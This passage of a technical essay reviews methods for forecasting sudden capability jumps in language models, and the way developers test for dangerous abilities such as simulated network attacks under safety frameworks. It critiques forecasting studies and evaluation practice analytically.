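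The proposed mechanism has similar problems. Dividing both scores by the width of the network makes the correlation positive, but Amin concedes that dividing by a shared, growing number can produce a positive correlation by itself. Amin also claims in the abstract that an intervention "corrects" 60 percent of bad outputs, but reports in the main text only that it changed the output on 60 percent of prompts. Earlier work found that TruthfulQA scores can fall and then rise as models get larger, but the preprint is not a sound basis for saying at what size they start to rise.

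### Easy and hard questions that cancel out

The contest looked for tasks on which the total score fell as models grew. In *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wu and Lo (2024) studied tasks on which the total stays flat and then jumps, to see whether it was masking a fall. They tested 56 open models from 19 families on six multiple-choice tasks with reported emergent abilities, including MMLU, arithmetic and questions in Persian.

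They score a model by the probability p that it gives to the correct option, as a share of the total for all options:

$$\text{score} = -\,\text{average of }(1-p)^2$$

A perfect model scores zero, and a model that gives four options equal probability scores −0.56. Unlike the ordinary Brier score, this one does not depend on how the remaining probability is divided among the wrong options.

For each task, Wu and Lo marked the point on the graph of accuracy against training compute where accuracy starts to climb. On MMLU they put this threshold at about 3.2 × 10²² FLOPs. They then averaged each question's score over all models below the threshold, sorted the questions by that average, and divided them into ten equal groups.

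On the hardest questions, performance fell with compute and then rose. On the easiest questions, it rose, fell, and rose again, with the second rise starting roughly at the threshold. Wu and Lo argue that the two trends cancel at first, so overall performance stays flat, and that it climbs once both groups improve. Three tasks that improve steadily with scale didn't show this pattern.

The paper attributes the initial fall in performance on hard questions to distractors, which are wrong options that look right. One MMLU question asks where heat doesn't flow from and to. Models below the threshold gave the correct option an average probability of 18 percent, the lowest of all the options. They gave 29 percent to an option that would be correct if the question said "does" instead of "doesn't".

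For the easy questions, they point to deep double descent, in which error on new data falls as networks grow, rises around the size at which a network can just fit its training data, and then falls again. This explanation is hard to apply to large language models, which, as Arora and Goyal note, barely overfit their training text.

### The Slice-and-Sandwich forecast

Wu and Lo use the two trends to forecast the jump, with a method they call Slice-and-Sandwich. It uses only models below the threshold and sorts the questions into three groups. The forecaster fits one polynomial to the easy group's scores and another to the hard group's, as functions of the logarithm of compute x. The middle group is left out, and the forecast for the whole task is the average of the two curves:

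$$F(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(F_{\text{easy}}(x) + F_{\text{hard}}(x)\right)$$

A straight line fitted to the same small models then converts this score into accuracy.

On MMLU, Slice-and-Sandwich predicted the rise, but a sigmoid (an S-shaped curve) fitted to the same models' accuracy did not. On arithmetic, the sigmoid gave a reasonable forecast but missed the acceleration. On a test of analogies, Slice-and-Sandwich somewhat overestimated the rise, while the sigmoid predicted a flat line.

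Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because Wu and Lo chose the threshold by looking at models on both sides of it, and that threshold determines which models enter the fit. A forecaster who has only the smaller models doesn't know whether the jump will come with the next model or after a hundredfold increase in compute. When Wu and Lo stopped at about 2.0 × 10²² FLOPs on MMLU instead of 3.2 × 10²², their standard method no longer forecast well.

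The choice of polynomials also partly determines the forecast. Wu and Lo use degree 2 for hard questions because they expect performance to follow a U, and degree 5 for easy ones because they expect it to rise, fall and rise again. A degree-2 curve that bends upwards has to rise eventually, and it never levels off. The curves forecast poorly with degree 4 or 6 for hard questions, or degree 7 for easy ones. In another test, the researchers dropped the easy questions and shifted the hard group's curve up to the level of the total. This upward-turning curve was enough to beat the sigmoid on MMLU and the Persian questions, but not on arithmetic.

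### Could the sorting produce the pattern?

Part of the cancellation is arithmetic. The groups are equal in size, so the total is the average of their scores. If the total is flat and one group improves, another has to get worse. The cancellation alone therefore can't explain the flat total, and we still need to explain why the groups' scores change at all.

Sorting questions by how often models answer them correctly can make the groups' scores move even if no model has learned anything. Suppose 40 small models guess at random on questions with four options. By luck, some questions get more correct answers than others. The tenth of questions with the most correct answers will average about 37 percent accuracy, and the tenth with the fewest about 13 percent. A new model that also guesses but wasn't used for the sorting will score about 25 percent on both groups. On a graph, accuracy falls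 on the "easy" questions and rises on the "hard" ones exactly where the models used for sorting end, which in Wu and Lo's study is the threshold.

*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) seems to have a similar flaw. It reports 115 problems on which small models average 66.1 percent and large ones 41.5 percent, and cites the fact that all 115 favour small models as evidence of a systematic effect. If the problems were chosen because small models scored higher on them, all 115 would favour small models even without a systematic effect, and chance would exaggerate the average gap.

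Random luck can't explain why the trends bend below the threshold, where every model took part in the sorting. A habit that many small models share could. Suppose they tend to prefer options that repeat words from the question, and this has nothing to do with which option is right. With four options, the habit picks the right answer to a quarter of the questions, and sorting will label those easy. If d is now the share of questions answered by habit and r the share answered by the correct rule, accuracy is

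$$\text{easy} = r + d + \frac{1-r-d}{4}, \qquad \text{hard} = r + \frac{1-r-d}{4}, \qquad \text{all} = r + \frac{1-r}{4}$$

The habit drops out of the total completely. In an invented series of four models:

| Habit (d) | Correct rule (r) | Easy questions | Hard questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.6 | 0 | 70% | 10% | 25% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 48% | 28% | 33% |
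| 0 | 0.8 | 85% | 85% | 85% |

This reproduces all three of Wu and Lo's curves without double descent, and without any real difference in difficulty between the groups.

One of their examples of an easy question also supports this. When asked what is made from cacao seeds, a Pythia model with 160 million parameters gave chocolate a probability of 71 percent. The model with a billion parameters gave it 32 percent, the same as it gave soy sauce. The smaller model probably didn't know more about cacao, and some other preference may have happened to favour the right option.

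Other checks in the paper leave the question open. When Wu and Lo used the raw probability of the correct answer instead of its share among the options, the dips disappeared on arithmetic and the Persian questions. They argue that raw probabilities on hard questions are too close to zero to reveal a distractor. The same procedure produced no such pattern on the three steadily improving tasks, which is some evidence against a pure sorting effect. But small models already do better than chance on those tasks, so sorting the questions would depend more on real differences in difficulty and less on luck.

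A better test would sort the questions using the scores of half the small models, then plot the scores of the other half. The pattern would remain if it came from a tendency the models share, but not if it came from luck. Wu and Lo's three robustness checks vary the polynomials, the cutoff and the number of groups, but don't split the models.

### When the correct rule should win

*The Information-Theoretic Imperative* (2025) offers a theoretical reason why a shallow rule should eventually be replaced by a general one. It treats learning as compression. A shortcut that works only in some contexts has to be stored with corrections for the others, so it takes more space as the data become more varied, while a rule that holds everywhere has to be stored only once.

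A simple calculation illustrates the idea. Suppose the shortcut takes K₁ bits to describe and the correct rule K₂, which is more. The shortcut fails on a share ε of the training examples, and each failure costs b bits to correct. After D examples, the correct rule is the cheaper description if

$$D > \frac{K_2 - K_1}{\varepsilon\, b}$$

Suppose the correct rule takes a million more bits than the shortcut, and each failure of the shortcut adds 10 bits. The switch then comes at 100 million examples if the shortcut fails once in 1,000, and at 10 billion if it fails once in 100,000. Shortcuts that rarely fail should therefore last longest. This would fit Memo Trap, since writers seldom change the end of a famous quote.

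The paper proposes an experiment in which a network learns from data that fit both a stable rule and a shortcut, and the shortcut then fails in more and more settings. It presents the result as a prediction to be tested, and real networks don't necessarily learn the shortest description. In the question-forming experiment by Zhao and colleagues, for example, the network never stopped using the wrong grammatical rule in some runs. Using the inequality to forecast a reversal would also require identifying the shortcut and knowing how often it fails in the training text.

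## Methods for predicting a jump before it happens

A forecaster has to measure different things depending on the cause of the jump. If the scoring rule creates it, the probability of the correct answer already rises with scale among smaller models, so the forecaster can extrapolate that trend and convert it into a score. If the task requires several skills at once, the forecaster needs a separate trend for each skill and an estimate of how often the failures coincide. Jumps that come from percolation or follow a plateau are harder to predict because the score may show no trend beforehand. The forecaster has to know which variable drives the change, such as the number of links between facts or the strength of an attention pattern, and the value at which the ability appears.

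If chance decides which runs succeed, the best possible forecast is a probability. Baherwani and colleagues found that the share of Pythia models that learned to copy a number rose with model size, so a forecaster could extrapolate that share. A single training run can't disprove a 70 percent forecast, but a series of forecasts can be tested. Suppose someone forecasts a 90 percent chance for each of ten unrelated abilities. If those forecasts are right, there is only about a 1 percent chance that six or fewer appear.

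Forecasters rarely know the mechanism beforehand, so most published methods assume a shape for the curve and extend it.

### From scale to loss, and from loss to score

Forecasters usually predict a model's loss from its scale, then its task score from the loss. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, used this method to forecast the scores of two open OLMo 2 models on eight multiple-choice tests. One model had 7 billion parameters and was trained on about 4 trillion tokens, and the other had 13 billion parameters and was trained on about 5 trillion. They fitted the formulas for both steps to 16 small "ladder" models with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Training them took less than 1 percent of the compute used for the two large models.

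The loss in this method is the loss on the correct answer to each question, divided by the answer's length in bytes. For MMLU, the first fitted formula has the same form as the Chinchilla formula:

$$L(N,D) = \frac{38.07}{N^{0.23}} + \frac{100.09}{D^{0.24}} + 0.45$$

The second is an S-shaped curve, which the team fitted to about 1,400 copies of the ladder models saved during training:

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{0.74}{1+e^{-4.83\,(L-0.62)}}$$

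At a very high loss, the accuracy formula gives 26 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the two formulas give a loss of 0.75 and an accuracy of about 51 percent. The printed constants are rounded, and the team's own forecast was within 0.6 points of the measured accuracy of about 49 percent.

| Test | Error for 7 billion parameters (points) | Error for 13 billion (points) |
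|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Social IQa (social situations) | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| OpenBookQA (science facts) | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| ARC Easy | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| ARC Challenge | 10.4 | 11.1 |

The average error was about 4 points. A small error in the predicted loss can become a large error in the predicted accuracy. At the steepest point of the HellaSwag curve, an error of 0.01 in the loss moves the predicted accuracy by 2.3 points. The HellaSwag prediction was still accurate because the predicted loss was within about 1 percent of the real one, whereas the predicted loss on ARC Easy was off by 13 to 16 percent. Tests whose loss fluctuated a lot between the last saved copies of a small model also tended to have larger errors. The team left out BoolQ and WinoGrande because they were too noisy, so the average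 covers only tests chosen partly for their predictability.

These forecasts also avoided the jump, because Bhagia and colleagues inserted each answer into the text and compared the losses. Small models make measurable progress in this format. When models had to answer with a letter, the small ones often did no better than guessing, and the team couldn't fit the second formula to their results. The two large models also guessed at first, but their accuracy then rose rapidly on every test at once, at around step 70,000 for the smaller model and step 20,000 for the larger.

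By the 6ND rule, those steps correspond to 1.2 × 10²² and 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, more than six times the compute of the largest ladder model. The two figures are close, so the jump may depend on a threshold in compute, though two runs are too few to establish one. Scores jumped at the same time across tests, which suggests that the models were learning to use the letter format. To forecast MMLU scores in this format, the team had to use copies of the large models saved after the jump, from as late as halfway through training. The errors were below half a point, but this method couldn't have predicted the jump itself.

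### When loss is a poor guide to the score

The second step works only if models with the same loss get the same score. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), models with 14 to 600 million parameters fell on a single curve of score against loss for each task, whether they had trained on repeated text or on paraphrases. But *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) describes a later stage of training in which three configurations reached successively lower losses and successively worse task scores. The report says this may be because the training data in that stage did not match the tasks.

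Such failures are common in the data that Lourie and colleagues reanalysed, from models Gadre and colleagues had trained on several text collections. Scores followed a linear trend on 18 of the 46 tasks (39 percent). On the other 28, scores fell as the loss improved, changed direction, fluctuated widely, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose sharply.

The 39 percent counts only tasks that follow a straight line, so it understates what a forecaster could do. The breakthrough tasks fit an S-shaped curve better, and the second step of Bhagia and colleagues' method could describe such a curve once it had started to rise. Some of the noisy tasks might look more regular if they had more questions. But a forecaster who has only the flat part of a breakthrough curve can't distinguish it from the curve of a task with no trend.

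Changes in the setup could also reverse a conclusion. When Lourie and colleagues measured the loss on C4, a collection of web text, models trained on the RedPajama collection seemed to improve sooner than models trained on C4 at CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation. When they measured the loss on computer code instead, the C4 models seemed to improve sooner. A developer comparing training data could therefore pick either collection, depending on which text they used to measure the loss.

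The same test can also show different trends in two teams' data. CommonsenseQA scores changed direction in the data from Gadre's team but followed a clean trend in another team's data. The two teams used different architectures, prompts and numbers of answer options. BoolQ showed no trend in the second team's data only because its models covered too narrow a range of losses.

*Small-Scale Experiments* describes a match between loss and capability under fixed training data, which answers the objection about comparing text collections. But the match isn't enough to predict a jump, because it only means that models with equal loss get similar scores. Scores can still be flat over the whole range of losses that existing models cover, as Du and colleagues found for MMLU above a loss of 2.2.

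### Skipping the loss

Krajewski and colleagues respond to pessimism about forecasting by predicting accuracy directly from compute. In their comparison, the direct formula had an average error of 1.5 points, compared with 4.4 and 4.7 for two versions of the two-step method. They attribute the two-step method's larger error to errors compounding from one step to the next.

Bhagia and colleagues found the opposite. When they merged their two steps into one formula, average errors were above 30 points. The number of constants may explain the difference. They fitted seven constants to 16 finished models, while the Apple team fitted two per benchmark to many more runs, all with the same ratio of tokens to parameters.

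Krajewski and colleagues found that extrapolation was reliable only above a compute threshold, which differed between tasks, and that the constants depend on the training data. When they trained models on C4 alone, scores on code and mathematics stayed at the level of guessing. The original models' training data had included code and mathematics, so a forecast of these scores from their curves would have been badly wrong.

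*Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (October 2026) forecast 64.7 percent accuracy on question answering for a large run, which then scored 62.0 percent. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (October 2026) screened eleven benchmarks and kept the eight that had enough questions and on which scores rose clearly with compute. Among those it dropped, WinoGrande scores stayed at 50.8 percent, where guessing earns 50, and BoolQ scores fell. This screening makes sense for comparing models, but forecasters who select benchmarks the same way leave out the tasks on which a jump might still be coming.

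### Moving the threshold by fine-tuning

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) forecast abilities from models that still do no better than guessing. They found that briefly training a model on examples of a task makes the ability appear in weaker models, which have higher loss. More examples shift the loss threshold further. By measuring this shift, they could estimate the threshold for a model that sees only a few worked examples in its prompt (few-shot performance).

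They describe the score as a flat line followed by a slope:

$$\text{score} = A\,\max(E - L,\,0) + B$$

Here L is the loss on ordinary text, B the score from guessing, A the steepness of the rise, and E the loss at which the rise begins. The threshold E depends on the number of fine-tuning examples D:

$$E(D) = k\,(\log D)^{\alpha} + C$$

The team fitted all the constants together, then set D to the number of examples in the prompt. With invented values of k = 0.05, α = 1 and C = 1.6, the loss threshold is 2.03 for 5,000 examples, 1.91 for 500 and 1.68 for five. A model with a loss of 1.85 would show the ability after fine-tuning on 500 examples, but its loss would have to fall below 1.68 before a five-example prompt worked. The smallest useful training sets had a few hundred examples, so the curve below that size is an extrapolation.

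Snell and colleagues fitted the formula to saved copies of OpenLLaMA with 3 billion parameters and checked it against versions with 7 and 13 billion. The tasks were MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and CoLA, which asks whether a sentence is grammatical. All four predicted thresholds were within 0.1 nats of the true ones. They then removed the best small models from the fit, step by step, to see how early a forecast could work. On MMLU, the forecasts worked with up to 4.3 times less compute than the earliest model with the ability. The limit was 3.9 times less on GSM8K, 2.3 on CoLA and 1.9 on CommonsenseQA.

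An error of 0.1 nats is large compared with those distances. The team's conversion for another model family, LLaMA 2, equates a drop of about 0.15 nats with growth from 70 to 325 billion parameters. At that rate, 0.1 nats is nearly a threefold difference in size. Many of the errors were much smaller than 0.1, so the method is probably more accurate than its criterion for success implies. On GSM8K, though, one forecast failed between two that succeeded, and the 3.9 is measured from the earlier success.

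The larger models were not used in the fit, but they did influence the choice of method. Snell and colleagues compared several formulas and settings on the same four tasks, judging them against the known thresholds, so the method could perform worse on new tasks. They also correctly predicted that a second version of OpenLLaMA, trained on different data, would acquire MMLU at a higher loss on held-out text than the first, though this comparison didn't require predicting an exact value.

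They also forecast an ability that no model in the series had. On APPS, a set of difficult programming problems, even the largest LLaMA 2 model solved only 0.16 percent on the first attempt. They estimated from the effect of fine-tuning that the ability would appear at around 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. The forecast remains untested because checking it would require a larger model trained on the same data.

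It's also unclear why fine-tuning moves the threshold. It may speed up a change that further pretraining would cause anyway, or it may reveal something the model has already learned. The team suspects that the method will work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills that a small set of examples can't teach.

### Signals from inside the model

Researchers can also watch for a component that forms before the ability does. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, applied this method to induction heads, which need a previous-token head to form first in an earlier layer. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, changing only the seed, and recorded when each head formed.

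The models learned to copy between steps 5,650 and 7,400. In each run, the previous-token head passed a fixed strength about 975 steps before the model learned to copy, or roughly 15 percent of the training time. Runs in which the head formed earlier also learned to copy earlier, with a rank correlation of 0.977. An alarm based on the training loss ranked the runs equally well, but it went off only 50 steps before the ability appeared, when the jump was already under way.

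Howe used half of the runs to set a forecast window 300 steps wide. The window contained the actual time of the jump in all 15 remaining runs. Jump times varied by 1,750 steps between seeds, so this is much more precise than giving the same forecast for every run. Howe then tested the rule, without changing it, on a wider model and on a new artificial language. The forecasts were right in all 10 runs of the wider model and in 9 of 10 runs on the new language.

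The fixed delay stopped working when Howe halved the learning rate or the batch size, because either change more than doubled the delay. A proportional rule worked better across 80 runs, in which copying appeared at about 1.19 times the alarm time. A window based on this rule correctly predicted when copying would appear in all five runs at a new learning rate. But the window is much less precise, extending from step 5,550 to step 6,800 for an alarm at step 5,000.

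The rate of false alarms depended on the language. Howe built one in which attending to the previous token was useful even without copying, and trained ten models that couldn't learn to copy. The alarm went off in all ten. When the alarm also required copying to have begun improving, there were no false alarms in 33 runs where the ability couldn't form. With that many runs, the true rate could still be as high as 9 percent.

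Howe knew which head to watch because Olsson and colleagues had already studied models that could copy and worked out how they did it. For most abilities, nobody has identified such a precursor. Researchers usually find one by analyzing a network that already has the ability, then tracing the component back through versions saved earlier in training.

More general signals, such as the weight movements that Barak and colleagues tracked in sparse parity, don't require a known component, but they can be misleading. In separate grokking experiments, Howe tried a signal that required no labelled answers. It seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, but it raised false alarms in a follow-up test and turned out to have mostly detected the changes Howe had made to the training.

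### What a fair forecast requires

A fair test can use only information that was available before the jump. Every model in the fit must still score at chance, and the forecaster can't use larger models to decide where scores start to rise above chance. Slice-and-Sandwich doesn't meet this condition because Wu and Lo located the threshold using models on both sides of it. The forecaster also has to fix the tasks, the formula and the margin of error before the result exists, because otherwise it's too easy to keep whichever version happened to work.

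A test of a prediction method should include abilities or runs in which no jump occurs, because otherwise a method that always predicts a jump would appear accurate. It should also compare the forecast with a simple guess, such as the average time at which the jump occurred in earlier runs. If results vary with the random seed, the test needs several runs of the same size.

| Method | Fitted only below the threshold? | Rule fixed in advance? | How far ahead |
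|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps, Bhagia and colleagues | No | No, they compared variants on the large models | 80 to 200 times the compute of the largest ladder model |
| Direct formula, Krajewski and colleagues | No, they excluded scores near guessing | Not reported | Up to 6.7 times the compute |
| Fine-tuning, Snell and colleagues | Almost: three copies were slightly past it on GSM8K | No, they compared variants on the same tasks | 1.9 to 4.3 times the compute |
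| Internal signal, Howe | Yes, within each new run | Yes, in three tests | About the last sixth of the time before the jump |

The longest forecasts therefore come from models that have already begun to improve at the task. PassUntil can sometimes detect this improvement earlier by measuring very low success rates, but its forecasts extended only to models 1.6 times the size of the largest model in the fit.

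Of these methods, only Howe's has passed a test with a rule fixed in advance and models that still lacked the ability. That success is limited to one simple ability in very small models, and it comes from a single-author preprint. Howe registered the predictions in a public code repository, not with an independent body. The method predicts when an ability will appear during a training run that is already under way, so a developer can't use it to predict whether the next, larger model will have an ability that the current one lacks. None of the methods has passed such a test across model sizes, and according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers can't yet tell whether new methods will make sudden abilities easier to forecast.

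## Watching for sudden dangerous capabilities

Since no method reliably predicts which abilities the next model will have, developers have to test for dangerous ones as they develop it. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, argue that developers have a strong incentive to build the model before they know what it can do. They can use scaling laws to predict what a lower loss will cost, and a lower loss usually comes with better results across many tasks, so a large model is an unusually predictable investment. But developers can't tell from the loss which abilities will appear, or at what model size, and some may be harmful.

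Three-digit addition is one example. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1 percent of sums right, the 13-billion-parameter model got 8 percent, and the largest, with 175 billion, got 80 percent. The jump looks abrupt on a graph, but a developer could have had some warning. The GPT-3 models all trained on the same amount of text, so the largest used about 13 times as much compute as the one that scored 8 percent. A developer who started from that smaller model and tested at every fourfold increase in compute would have seen one more score before reaching the largest model.

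That warning helps only if someone is testing arithmetic. Ganguli and colleagues also worry about abilities that nobody looks for. As an example, they asked language models to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend, a use they oppose. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent for COMPAS, a risk-scoring tool for defendants. Accuracy rose with model size without a sudden jump, but a developer could still have missed the ability, because nobody had trained the models for this task and there was no particular reason to test it.

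### A simulated attack in 32 steps

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, does test for one dangerous ability in detail. One of its tests simulates an attack on a company network in 32 steps, which it estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps and never finished. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and became the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. A later checkpoint of the same model finished 6 of 10, as the institute reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

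If every step were equally hard and independent of the others, the product formula would turn these completion rates into reliabilities per step. The last column assumes that an attempt ends at the first failed step:

| Completion rate | Reliability per step | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.87 | 6 |
| 30% | 0.96 | 18 |
| 60% | 0.98 | 25 |

Increasing the success rate per step from 0.87 to 0.96 raises the completion rate from almost nothing to 30 percent. But the measured step counts don't fit the table well. Under the same assumptions, a model that averages 16 steps would finish about 22 percent of its attempts, and one that averages 22 steps would finish 46 percent. The two models actually finished 0 and 30 percent. Completion rates would be lower than predicted if late steps were harder than early ones, though with ten attempts per model the difference could also be chance.

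Independence is doubtful for other reasons too. A model can retry a difficult step, but the tokens it uses are then unavailable for later steps. This matters because AISI found that models kept making progress as their token budgets grew, up to the limit of 100 million tokens. Models also get stuck at particular points. In a second simulation, of an industrial system, Mythos Preview at first did not get past the parts that involved ordinary office computers.

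Counting steps still gives a much earlier warning than counting completions. Opus 4.6 was already getting halfway when it had no completions. Completion counts from ten attempts are also very noisy. If two equally capable models make ten attempts each and succeed three times in total, all three successes will belong to the same model about 21 percent of the time. Step counts can mislead too, because half the steps may be much less than half the difficulty. A model could stay at 16 steps for a long time because it can't do the 17th.

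### Steady averages and steep single tests

Broad measures of ability have moved more steadily. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score, on a scale where GPT-5 scores 150. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen at a steady rate of 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. OpenAI's o1 beat the previous record by about 6 points in December 2024. From then until June 2026, no new record beat the last by more than 3.2 points, which is about the uncertainty in a single score.

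METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks that models can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length, in working time for a human expert, at which a model should succeed half the time. METR estimates it by fitting an S-shaped curve to results on over a hundred software tasks. If t is the time an expert needs and h the horizon, the chance of success is

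$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

The constant β determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. With β = 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. AISI calculates from METR's data that the 80% horizon has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024.

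A steady doubling of the horizon would give plenty of warning about any task that followed the fitted curve. With β = 1, the horizon has to grow 81-fold for success on a task to rise from 10 to 90 percent, which takes over two years at 4.2 months per doubling. But the curve describes an average over tasks of varying difficulty, and success on a single task can rise much faster.

ARC-AGI-3 is an example. It tests whether an agent can work out the rules of unfamiliar game-like environments, all of which humans can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported scores of 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 in spring 2026, 30.2 percent for Claude Opus 5 in July, and 62.7 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September. The same three models have about 155, 162 and 166 points on Epoch's index.

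The contrast was even sharper in the institute's newest simulation, Zero Energy. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes it as a better-protected network in which the designers had left no deliberate way in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it could finish, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The institute had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, as Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports.

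GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that always failed, and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, have similar scores on other measures. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives Sol 162 points on Epoch's index and Astra 166, a difference of less than four months of progress at the usual rate. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of everyday computer use, OpenAI reports 65.7 percent for Sol and 72.6 percent for Astra. These scores alone gave no reason to expect a change from complete failure to complete success.

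This doesn't prove that the underlying ability jumped, because an all-or-nothing result can't show how close GPT-5.6 Sol came. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than the institute intended. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that the institute had disabled the models' safeguards and that nobody was defending the network, so success there doesn't show that a model could defeat a competent security team.

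### When the test is too easy

A steady trend also becomes hard to see once models solve the hardest tasks in a test. In May 2026, METR considered measurements of horizons above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had. AISI had the same problem with its collection of shorter security tasks. Mythos Preview solved all six tasks of more than eight hours on every attempt, even with a tight token limit. If a model never fails, the results can't show how far its horizon extends beyond the longest task.

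Estimates of the trend on those tasks changed quickly too. The institute put the doubling time at 8 months in November 2025 and revised it to 4.7 months in February 2026. The next two models it reported on, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, exceeded both trends, and the institute couldn't tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

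Benchmarks can give false alarms as well. Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none of them, including the two with the highest index scores, met the standard expected of an employee. Naam argues from company data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of real research tasks AI can handle has grown much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart suggest. A fast rise in test scores therefore doesn't prove that practical danger has risen equally fast.

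### Thresholds and the margin below them

AI developers have written safety frameworks that set out how they will respond to test results. A framework sets a capability threshold, such as the ability to give substantial help to someone building a biological weapon, and requires stronger safeguards before a model crosses it. OpenAI's 2025 framework has two levels, "High" for models that could make existing routes to severe harm more effective and "Critical" for models that could open new ones. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels.

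The first versions of these frameworks tied testing to increases in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms. OpenAI's 2023 framework called for tests at every twofold increase and Anthropic's 2023 policy at every fourfold increase, while Google DeepMind's 2024 framework aimed for tests at every sixfold increase. The Anthropic and Google DeepMind documents also called for tests every three months, to catch improvements from fine-tuning. The companies have since rewritten all three documents, so these numbers may not match current practice.

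Anthropic's first policy also included a safety buffer. Its tests were supposed to detect a warning level of ability, which a model would reach with a sixth of the compute needed for the dangerous level. Because this sixfold buffer was larger than the fourfold increase in compute between tests, a model shouldn't have been able to go from below the warning level to above the dangerous level from one test to the next.

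Whether a sixfold buffer is enough depends on why the ability appears suddenly. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it succeeds at a long task 50 percent of the time, and the negative logarithm of the success rate is inversely proportional to compute. A model with a sixth of the compute would then succeed once in 64 attempts on average. A tester who made ten attempts would have an 85 percent chance of seeing no successes, and would need about 190 attempts to have a 95 percent chance of seeing one. Help Net Security gives a median cost of $168 for a GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy. At that price, 190 attempts would cost about $32,000, which is little for a large developer.

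Counting completed steps would take even fewer attempts. If the task has 32 equally reliable steps and an attempt ends at the first failure, the smaller model completes an average of 7 steps and the dangerous one 23, a difference that a few attempts would reveal. The buffer therefore works well for this kind of jump, as long as success doesn't rise much more steeply than assumed. If the negative logarithm of the success rate is inversely proportional to the square of compute, a model with a sixth of the compute succeeds about once in 70 billion attempts, and only the step count is useful.

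When a jump follows a plateau, the score may not change until the ability appears, so more attempts or a lower alarm level won't help. The tester needs another signal, such as the performance of a fine-tuned copy. The fine-tuning forecasts by Snell and colleagues reached further ahead than a fourfold testing interval on only one of their four tasks. This suggests testing at every doubling of compute, though even that interval would have been slightly too long for one of the tasks.

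When an ability depends on luck in training, developers need a different kind of margin, because a negative test of one model doesn't rule out the ability in another run of the same size. In the earlier example of neurons with lucky starting weights, the chance of success rose from 10 to 95 percent over a 28-fold increase in width, a range too wide for a buffer of four or six times to cover. A developer could train several smaller models with different seeds and treat the first success in any of them as the warning. For percolation, developers have no basis for choosing a margin, because nobody knows how to calculate the threshold for real text.

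Some thresholds are also hard to recognise from the outside. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* describes a METR investigation of how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. After reading the report, METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own policy. The doubled rate depends partly on models Anthropic hadn't released, so people tracking only public models could have missed it.

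### Does frequent testing give enough warning?

The optimistic view builds on the argument by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo that many jumps disappear under a better metric. If dangerous tasks consist of many steps, and models improve at those steps gradually, then regular tests with partial credit should give warning before a model can complete a whole task. The 32-step simulation supports this view, since Opus 4.6 got halfway through before any model finished. The institute responded by building harder tests. Testing also costs little compared with training, so a developer could test far more often than the early frameworks required.

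This view is most convincing for abilities that someone has already identified and divided into steps. It is less convincing when even a continuous metric shows no progress beforehand, as with copying in one of the Pythia models and the two exams that Du and colleagues rescored. Nobody has shown that a dangerous ability arrived this way, but these cases show that scoring with partial credit doesn't guarantee a warning.

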